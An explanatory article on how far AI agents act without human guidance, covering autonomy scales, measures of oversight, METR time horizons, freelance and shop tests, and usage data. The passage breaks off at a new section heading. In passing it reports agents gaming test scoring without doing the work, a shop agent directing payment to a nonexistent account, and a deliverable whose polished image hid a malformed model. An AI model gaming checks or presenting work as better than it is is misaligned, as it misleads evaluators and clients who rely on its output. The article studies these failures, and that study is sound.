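# How far AI agents act without human guidance, and when to give them decision authority

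## What does it mean for an AI agent to act without human guidance?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns an answer. Companies use agents to set prices, write software and handle customer complaints. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. To delegate is to give the agent a task along with some of the choices needed to carry it out. The agent's autonomy is how much it does and decides between points of human involvement. Most disputes about autonomy are about how many choices the agent gets, and which ones.

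### Agents that learn

The field has no standard definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the term and of ways to test for it, compares two company definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. A fixed overnight script that pays invoices would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but would certainly not meet Anthropic's. To count agents in real-world use, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more simply, as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages.

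A learning-based agent is an AI system, trained on data or by reward, that takes actions towards a goal. It need not contain a language model. One example is a program that sets prices for a seller on an online marketplace. In a hand-written version, somebody chooses a rule, such as "charge one per cent less than the cheapest rival, but never less than cost", and anyone who reads the rule can predict the price. In a version trained by reward, a method called reinforcement learning, the designer instead supplies a range of prices and a reward, normally profit. The program tries prices, records the profit that follows, and shifts towards the prices that earned the most in similar circumstances. Nobody writes the resulting pricing policy, and it can surprise people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a primer for economists, cites experiments in which independent pricing algorithms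 reached prices above the competitive level.

A coding agent, such as the Codex agent that OpenAI released in May 2025, is built on a language model, a neural network trained first to predict the next word of a text and then trained further. Software around the model lets it open files, edit them, run commands and see the results. Given a bug to fix, the agent picks which files to read, makes a change, runs the tests and tries something else if they fail. A hand-written script can also edit files and run tests, but only in an order that a programmer fixed beforehand. Lassiter and Bent make the general point that systems consisting only of condition-action rules ("if this, do that") can act only in situations that their designers had fully considered in advance.

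When programmers write automation by hand, they make the choices in advance, but a learned system still has some choices to make when it starts work. The people it acts for may not know how it will make them. Hadfield and Koh compare the reward used to train such a system to an incomplete contract. Like an employer writing a contract, a designer cannot specify everything that matters, and so cannot be sure what the trained system is optimising.

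### Four questions under one word

Suppose a shop uses a learning-based agent to handle refunds. The agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the shop's policy, and pays or refuses. It can settle claims of up to £50 alone but must send larger ones to a supervisor with a recommendation. One day the agent closes 100 cases. It settles 85 alone and sends 15 to the supervisor, who reads five and approves the other ten unread. How autonomous is the agent?

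One might mean by this what the agent *can do* unaided. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, use the word this way. They grade tasks by complexity *k*, roughly the number of distinct steps in the workflow, compute the agent's success rate SR(*k*) at each grade, and pick a success rate *H* that the user would find acceptable. Autonomy is then the hardest grade at which the agent still clears the bar:

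Autonomy = max { *k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H* }

The shop cannot calculate this number from its records. The 15 large claims went to the supervisor because of their size, regardless of how well the agent might have handled them, and nobody has yet checked whether the other 85 decisions were right. The number also depends on how one defines the task. Wang and colleagues observe that a system may fully automate a small task, such as programming a simple sorting routine, but only assist with a larger task that includes it, such as preparing a lecture on algorithms.

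An agent's permissions are separate from its skill. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. They argue that the developer chooses this level and that it does not follow automatically from better models. The £50 limit is such a choice. If the shop raises it to £500, the agent has more permission but the same skill. Permission to run alone also differs from the power to affect things. In one of their examples, an agent that can call only a calculator may run unsupervised, while one with a full set of tools stops to ask for feedback.

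*In use*, the agent settled 85 of the day's 100 cases alone. That figure depends on the customers as much as on the agent. It will fall in a week when people return more expensive goods, even if the agent and the limit stay the same.

The last question is which decisions the agent *settles*. The ten that the supervisor approved without reading are hard to classify. She had the right to refuse each one, but the outcome in all ten was what the agent had recommended.

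### Formal and real authority

Economists have a vocabulary for this, and it is older than language models. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. They were writing about firms, with human beings in both roles. A boss with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision. But a boss who knows little about the matter will usually do better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to pick an alternative blind, provided that the two do not want very different things. The boss then rubber-stamps, and real authority has passed to the subordinate without any change in the organisation chart. Overload is one common cause, since a manager with too much to oversee has no time to become informed about each item. Urgency is another: an examiner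 who first looks at a thesis when it lands on the desk is in a poor position to do anything but pass it. (Aghion and Tirole go on to model when a boss gains by giving up the formal right as well.)

The refund agent had decision authority, meaning the right to settle a choice without another party's approval, in 85 cases. The shop kept formal authority over the other 15, and over all 100 if a manager can still reverse a refund later. The agent had real authority in 95 cases, because the supervisor considered only five claims. That count may be too low, because if she read only the agent's summaries of those five, the agent's choice of facts may have largely settled them too.

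Approving without reading may be quite sensible if the agent's recommendations are good and her time is short. But it means that a count of approvals measures only formal authority, though people often assume it measures more.

### A scale of levels, and what it misses

Graded scales of automation go back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The best-known descendant is the set of levels for driving automation. Lassiter and Bent tabulate four recent scales for AI, which differ mainly in whether they grade the tasks the system performs, the role the system plays, or the role left to the human. The scale of Feng and colleagues grades the human's role, and its five levels are named after what the user does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scale in its scheme for sorting organisations' in-house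 agents by risk. Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

1. *Operator.* The user plans and directs the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
2. *Collaborator.* User and agent draw up a plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it at any time.
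3. *Consultant.* The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over.
4. *Approver.* The agent comes to the user only when it cannot proceed alone, because it needs a password, has hit a failure, or requires a signature for a consequential action.
5. *Observer.* The agent makes every choice. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

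Feng and colleagues keep the model and its tools the same at all five levels of autonomy to argue that autonomy is a matter of design.

The scale describes an agent's design well, but it is less useful for describing what happens when the person overseeing the agent is busy. Above £50, the refund agent is at level 4, with the supervisor as approver, but for the ten cases she didn't read, she did less than an observer, who would at least have watched. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions for level 4. They also concede that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to achieve something risky, it poses much the same risk as a level 5 agent.

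The scale also gives one grade to an agent that may need several. The refund agent works close to level 5 on small claims and at level 4 on large ones, and an average would describe neither. The scale also leaves out stakes, because Feng and colleagues deliberately treat an agent's tools as a separate matter. A level 5 calculator may deserve less worry than a level 3 agent with access to the company's bank account. Their proposed method of assigning a level also fits poorly with their own definition. An evaluator would first run the agent with no help, then add human involvement round by round until the agent reached a target success rate, and grade it by the least help that sufficed. This seems to test what the agent can do more than what its developer has decided to let it do.

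### Five measures

Researchers can choose from several measures that express autonomy as a number instead of a level. We can apply all of them to the refund agent if we also assume that every case takes it one minute and four actions (read the message, look up the order, check the policy, pay or refuse), and that the last case of the day is a small one.

The simplest measure is running time per turn. Anthropic measures a turn in its coding agent, Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. If the refund agent stops at each of its 15 referrals, the day has 16 turns averaging a little over six minutes. If it sets the referrals aside and continues to the end of the queue, the main turn lasts 100 minutes. The supervisor does the same work either way. Anthropic calls turn length an "imperfect proxy", since a faster model finishes the same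 work in less time and so looks less autonomous, while users who attempt harder tasks push the figure up. Turn length also can't be compared with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, so it reflects the task's difficulty rather than how long the model runs.

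Counting an agent's actions between human inputs gives a measure that doesn't depend on speed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts the actions that follow each prompt from the user. The refund agent takes 400 actions and receives 16 human inputs (the instruction to begin and 15 approvals), or 25 actions per input. Counting only the approvals that somebody read leaves six inputs, or about 67 actions per input. Wang and colleagues warn that raw action counts depend heavily on which actions an agent has available. For example, a new tool that looks up the order and checks the policy in one action would cut the refund agent's total by a quarter. If the shop's accounts department reviews a sample of refunds every Friday, that check won't appear in the agent's log or the count of inputs. Anthropic acknowledges the same gap in its data on agents that its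 customers build.

A third measure is the share of actions approved in advance. Many agents have an auto-approve setting, which lets them act without asking permission each time. The shop's £50 limit is a partial version of this setting. It covers 85 per cent of cases but 96 per cent of actions, because only the final step of a referred case needed a signature. The measure can overstate how far an agent acts without guidance, since a user may approve actions in advance and still watch the agent, ready to interrupt. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code both auto-approve more and interrupt more. The measure can also understate it, because the ten unread approvals count as case-by-case decisions even though the supervisor had in effect said yes before she saw the requests.

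The share of decisions made by the agent is a better measure of how far it acts without human guidance. In its study of coding sessions, Anthropic has a model list the meaningful decisions in each transcript, classify them as planning (what to do, and what counts as done) or execution (how to do it), and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. In the shop, the agent officially made 85 per cent of the refund decisions, but it had real authority over 95 per cent, because the supervisor approved ten claims without reading them. A transcript would support the lower figure, because it would show her approval but not whether she had read the claim. Both percentages count a £5 refund the same as a £500 one. If the small claims average £20 and the large ones £200, the agent officially decided only 36 per cent of the money at stake, or 79 per cent if the unread approvals are counted as its decisions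 (assuming those ten were average large claims). None of these figures includes the shop's single decision to set the limit at £50, which affected every case that day.

The most exact of the five comes from computer security. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, study agents that must ask a person before any action that their security policy does not clear. They define the task completion rate at *k* as the share of *n* tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* human interventions in each:

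TCR@*k* = (1/*n*) × (number of tasks completed with *k* or fewer interventions)

TCR@*k* is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions. At *k* = 0 it is the share completed with no help, and with *k* unlimited it is the agent's success rate. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of interventions across all completed tasks. If an agent correctly handles 100 refunds in a day, 85 without help and 15 with one intervention each, and each refund counts as a task, then TCR@0 is 85 per cent, TCR@1 is 100 per cent and the load is 15. If the whole day's queue counts as a single task, the completion rate is zero for every *k* up to 14 and 100 per cent from *k* = 15.

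Kolluri and colleagues count the points at which the agent would have had to ask, and assume that the person would have said yes. They calculate the load only for tasks that end in success, where the assumption is reasonable, but the measure still can't distinguish the five claims that the supervisor read from the ten that she did not. One intervention can also cover more actions than another. In one of their examples, an agent has to work through a ten-item to-do list in an email from an untrusted source. It can ask for approval ten times, or it can ask the user once to vouch for the email and then carry out all ten items alone, which reduces the load from ten to one. Whether the user has given up any control depends on how carefully she reads the email. The same would be true of a button in the shop's software that approved all 15 claims at once.

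## How much work can agents complete unaided in tests?

In most tests of agents, a tester gives the agent a task, leaves it alone until it finishes or exhausts its budget, and marks the result. The score is the completion rate at *k* = 0, and it depends heavily on the kind of task and how strictly it is marked. The best agents succeed about half the time on software tasks that a computer can mark and that take a skilled person many hours. On freelance projects that have to satisfy a client, the best completion rate published by mid-2026 was about one in six.

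### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which gave OpenAI's o3, then one of the best models, a time horizon of about 110 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks but kept the method, which it describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates.

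The agent then attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which it gamed the scoring without doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The formula that METR (2026) gives for the horizon corresponds to this curve, in which *t* is the task's length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

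The two numbers to estimate are *h*, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any success rate *p* follows by rearranging:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 50 per cent this is simply *h*. At 80 per cent it is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter.

METR put the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that links to METR's report on the model. Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent therefore cuts the horizon by a factor of more than five. These two figures imply a β of about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5's horizon would be about nine minutes at 90 per cent and half a minute at 99 per cent.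 Nobody has measured the 99 per cent horizon. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### Why the longest readings are unreliable

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take people about 12 hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates this interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time, so such a wide range means that the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are in the sample.

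METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough to measure the newest agents. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives the same model a horizon of about four hours at 80 per cent success. The human times used for comparison are also less certain for long tasks, because when METR (2026) released the enlarged set in January, it had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

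Even where the data are good, human time is an uneven measure of task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. METR's headline trend, in which the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and possibly faster since 2024, is measured in human time, so some of those doublings required less improvement than others.

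METR has tried to extend the scale with an update published in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

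### Small errors over many steps

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks. Suppose it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and any one of them spoils the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then 0.99^*n*, which is about 90 per cent for 10 steps and 37 per cent for 100. To have a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 steps, it would need to get each one right about 99.9 per cent of the time.

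The refund agent takes four actions per case. If it got each action right 99 per cent of the time, it would handle about 96 of its 100 daily cases correctly, but its chance of completing all 400 actions without a mistake would be below 2 per cent. Whether the agent is good enough depends on whether the shop can tolerate about four wrong refunds a day and whether anyone can find them.

Real agents don't follow this arithmetic exactly. They can sometimes notice and fix a mistake, as when a coding agent tries something else after a test fails. Their failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon is less than a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, whereas a constant risk of error per minute of work would make it about a third. METR also found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time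 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant risk would have given it a roughly even chance of success on almost all of them.

This makes delegation more promising if people can predict which tasks an agent will fail, because they can then keep those tasks and delegate the rest. They can't make that prediction from an average success rate.

### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test agents on work that somebody once paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 projects in 23 freelance fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and represents over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The median project took a professional around 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI.

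The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare its work with the paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good, with no partial credit for something like a nearly acceptable floor plan.

When the index came out, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports newer scores, current in July 2026: 15.8 per cent (38 of 240 projects) for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The rise took less than eight months.

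Some of that rise probably comes from a better test set-up. In the newer runs, each agent had a full desktop computer with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticised its work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Spending was capped at $50 a project, except for Fable 5, whose $150 cap was not far below the median price of the human work. The Center for AI Safety says none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it displays would pass as finished work. One of them, an engagement ring, is much better than earlier attempts but has crudely modelled prongs.

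The index also gives a reason not to apply METR's time horizons to other kinds of work. Its designers know how long each project took the professional, and they found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. An agent may be unable to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet it can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. An agent with a 12-hour horizon on software tasks may well fail at a one-hour job in another field.

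### Serving customers and running a shop

Customer service is closer to the refund agent's work. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models on 150 tasks at a simulated online retailer of computer parts. They work for Surge AI, which built the simulation and has a commercial interest in such environments. People with customer-support experience wrote the tasks, and the agents had to complete them alone using the retailer's databases. In December 2025 the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40 per cent of them. Stronger models have come out since, so the types of error will probably stay relevant longer than the failure rate.

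Weaker models used the tools wrongly. One searched for customers in the "gold" loyalty tier by entering "gold" as a customer number. Others gave up too easily. When a search for the brand "Vortex Labs" found nothing because the database spelled it as one word, several models told the customer that the shop didn't stock it. Stronger models tried another search. When they failed, it was more often through a lack of common sense. GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". One customer wanted a refund because her son had used her card without permission, and she had only realised when the package arrived. GPT-5 read the ticket but didn't move it to "returns", although the package's arrival made it a return. A refund agent could make the same mistake, and someone reading its log would see a sensible series of actions.

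Project Vend was a similar test with real money. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes below cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money. But they were still willing to agree to a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that US law bans onion futures.

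Project Vend involved one shop and a group of curious employees, so it can't establish a failure rate. But unlike most tests, it has the agent deal with people who have their own interests and will push for them, for example by haggling.

### Open-ended research

Research is harder to test because there is no answer key, so in its November update METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

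The likely explanation is that training by reward works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding and much of mathematics. Rewarding an agent for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

### How far test tasks resemble jobs

Tests concentrate on a narrow part of the economy. Wang and colleagues used a language model to match 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to the 1,016 occupations in an American government database. When they checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the model's matches about 90 per cent of the time. The benchmarks cluster in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 per cent of American employment. Management gets 1.4 per cent of the test examples and legal work 0.3 per cent, though the researchers class 88 per cent of management tasks and 70 per cent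 of legal tasks as digital. They suggest that benchmark designers have chosen fields where tasks are easy to state and answers easy to verify.

This gap doesn't prove that agents are bad at the untested work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on more than 6,000 job tasks that involve text. They found that performance improved continuously across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few. But a task that a language model can address in text is only one part of a job.

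METR's tasks differ from real jobs, even in software. They are self-contained, so an agent starts with about as much context as a newly hired contractor would. METR says its human times are probably too long for an employee who already knows the codebase, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't be assumed to replace a day of that employee's work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists further differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks penalise mistakes. He argues that METR should have led with its results for the messier half of its tasks, on which no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time. Those models are now old, but the gap between clean and messy tasks matters more than their scores. METR found the gap again in later work, when agents' scores fell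 substantially once it judged their output as a whole and not just by automatic tests.

The freelance projects are real commissions, but they too come with a clear brief and a definite end. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index alongside two other tests of paid work outside coding. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but they don't think even very high scores would show that an agent could do a whole job. For these tests, somebody has already decided what needs doing, gathered the files and written the brief, which is a large part of the work in many jobs. Laboratories have begun to publish results on their own daily tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a 46 per cent success rate in October 2026 on research tasks of two to four hours.

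### Why a good score does not remove the need for checking

A person deciding whether to leave an agent alone needs to know how it will do on the task at hand, but a success rate only describes a collection of tasks. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a system that succeeds half the time is in effect two different products, depending on whether someone checks its output. A programmer who reviews everything can keep the good results and discard the rest, which may save a lot of time, but a company that sends the output straight to customers sends them the failures too. The article puts the reliability needed for unsupervised commercial use between 95 and 99.9 per cent, depending on the field. METR publishes no time horizons for success rates above 80 per cent.

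Test scores also don't usually reflect how much harm a failure would do to an employer. In most benchmarks, an agent that does nothing and an agent that deletes the customer database both score zero on the task.

Failures can also be hard to see. For one architecture project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had to draw a floor plan and produce realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have been based on was crude and malformed. A client who opened only the picture might have paid for the work.

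The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to check projects for the index and tuned it until its overall pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human one. On two newer models not used in the tuning, the judge passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.25 per cent, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33 per cent. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can help to track progress. But about two-thirds of its GPT-5.5 passes were in excess of the human rate, and a firm that relied on it would have sent that work to clients.

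## How much do agents in everyday use do without a person stepping in?

People mostly leave agents alone for short stretches. In Anthropic's records, which are the most detailed, the typical stretch lasts less than a minute and about one in a thousand lasts longer than 40 minutes. The same records show a person taking part in at most about three-quarters of agents' actions. Staff at AI laboratories leave agents running for much longer. Nearly all the evidence comes from companies that sell agents or people who build them, and nobody has been able to use it to estimate what share of all work agents do without a person stepping in.

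### How long people leave a coding agent alone

Anthropic's February 2026 study drew partly on interactive Claude Code sessions from late September 2025 onwards. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the mix of sessions changed when the user base doubled after New Year, and that people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

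Someone who gives the agent 100 instructions a day would see a one-in-a-thousand long turn about once every ten days. Such a turn lasts as long as 60 median turns, so long turns make up a much larger share of the agent's running time than of its turn count.

Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run on full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and interrupting when something goes wrong. It also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

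The experienced users in the auto-approve data are unusually heavy users. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference between them and beginners may come from the kind of person who uses an agent that much, rather than from what they learned by using it.

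The agent causes many of the stops. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and asked for approval before acting in 11 per cent. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions), while 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions and may not stop at the right moments.

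### Actions with no person in sight

The other half of the study covers agents that Anthropic's customers build with its application programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests to Claude. Anthropic could not link these requests into sessions, so it sampled 998,481 single tool calls (actions such as running a command or looking up a record) and had Claude judge each one from its context. In 73 per cent of them, a person appeared to be in the loop in some way. In 80 per cent, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

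People were less involved in more complex tasks. They had some involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The 73 per cent is an upper bound on the share of calls with a person involved. Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was. So at least 27 per cent of the calls had nobody visibly involved. Someone may still have checked the results later, as in the refund shop's Friday check, but Anthropic can't see such reviews.

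The 0.8 per cent figure shows that irreversible actions are a small part of what agents do, but it doesn't measure how much damage one of them could cause. The refund agent takes four actions per case and only the last can move money, so at most a quarter of its actions would be irreversible even if no one could ever reverse a refund. Software engineering also accounts for nearly half the calls in the sample, and programmers can undo most edits to a file.

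Counting by tool call also gives long jobs more weight. Suppose a programmer approves all 400 edits that an agent makes in one project, while another agent answers 100 customers unattended, taking one action for each. A person is then involved in 80 per cent of the actions but only one of the 101 jobs.

Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Routine checks on whether computer systems were running were among the most autonomous work, scoring 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Cryptocurrency trading for profit scored 7.7 and 2.2, although Anthropic could not tell whether anyone had executed the trades. Actions that scored high on both scales were rare, and Anthropic suspects that many of them were security tests.

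### What the builders of agents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed builders online between April and November 2025. The survey drew 306 valid responses, and they analysed the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot. Of these agents, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

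Teams deliberately kept the runs short, giving up some capability in exchange for control. They told the researchers that reliability was their biggest problem. Many released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm and colleagues could catch them. Even when an agent served outside customers, it usually assisted an expert who checked the final output.

An agent can complete short runs without a person waiting for it. In 15 of the 20 interviewed cases the agent could work in the background, and some teams processed requests in batches every hour or overnight. One team's agent prepared insurance approvals for clinicians. Such an agent may take a few steps on each of several hundred files overnight, and a person may then review them in the morning. Whether the refund agent falls within the 68 per cent depends on what counts as a run. It does if a run is a single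 case, which takes four steps, but not if a run is everything the agent does between human inputs, which averages 25 actions.

Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events at the University of California, Berkeley, and through their own professional networks. They ask readers to treat the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey closed in October 2025, before several generations of stronger models came out.

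### Browser agents and agents that start themselves

People also use agents outside coding. Comet, a web browser from the search company Perplexity, has an agent that can click, fill in forms and buy things for its user. Yang and colleagues studied its use in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025). According to a summary of that study in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), early uses included productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, adds that most of Comet's use was in knowledge-intensive occupations. These findings show what people ask the agent to do, but not how often someone watches it work.

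Product design gives some indication of how much agents do on their own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agents on the market, places browser agents in the top two of five levels of autonomy. After sending a request, users of two of the five browser agents cannot easily step in until the agent finishes. Six of the 30, all business platforms, can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved while the task runs. Only 20 of the 30 have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and on some business platforms the only option is to stop every agent at once.

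An agent that starts on its own can go a long time without human input, and it won't appear in any count of turns, since a turn begins with a person's instruction. The index records what the products allow, but a company may configure the same platform to ask for approval at every step.

### Automated use in the Economic Index

Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a recurring study of what people use Claude for. It sorts conversations into automation, where the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input, and augmentation, where the user learns, iterates or gets feedback. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business uses through the API were automation, compared with about 50 per cent on Claude.ai, its chat service. Anthropic (2026) found that by November 2025 augmentation had risen to just over half of chat conversations, while automation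 remained dominant in the API.

These percentages can be consistent with the February study, in which a person appeared to be in the loop for 73 per cent of tool calls through the same API. The two studies use different samples and different units, and the index defines "automated" broadly. The term covers a plain instruction ("translate this document"), even if Claude returns the translation as text and the user checks it line by line. It also covers what Anthropic calls a feedback loop, in which the user asks for an edited email, reads it and asks for a more casual version. A conversation can therefore count as automated even when a person supervises closely, reading and correcting every draft.

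The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's index added a finer measure, with Claude rating how much each conversation left it to decide, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations and translations scored lowest, and apps, games and presentations highest. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than across chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. For scripts and snippets of code, the difference was 0.53 points.

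Part of the gap arises because people use Claude Code to make different things, but Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of it to people delegating more of the same tasks. The clearest case is blog posts, which took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork but a median of one human prompt in Claude Code. Better models don't explain the whole gap either, since Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used Anthropic's Sonnet models. However, people who write blog posts in a coding tool probably differ from those who write them in a chat window, and some may have spent weeks preparing instructions for the agent to reuse. It's also unclear from a single prompt whether the user read the post before publishing it.

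The ratings have no natural unit, so nobody can convert 0.37 points into hours or decisions. Anthropic's separate study of about 400,000 coding sessions is more informative about who decides, because it attributes each decision to the user or to Claude.

For the same edition, Anthropic surveyed its users and linked about 9,700 responses to a sample of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June 2026. People whose sessions were more automated said AI could do a larger share of their work tasks entirely on its own. They may have learned from experience what Claude can do, or they may have delegated more because they already thought it was capable. Over a third of all respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

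These are frequent users' beliefs about what AI could do. Anthropic dropped respondents with fewer than five sessions, and about 30 per cent of the rest worked in computing and mathematics, which employ 4 per cent of American workers. Respondents with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI can do today about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year did. The experienced respondents often said that AI lacks the judgement and awareness of context that their jobs require.

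### Inside the laboratories

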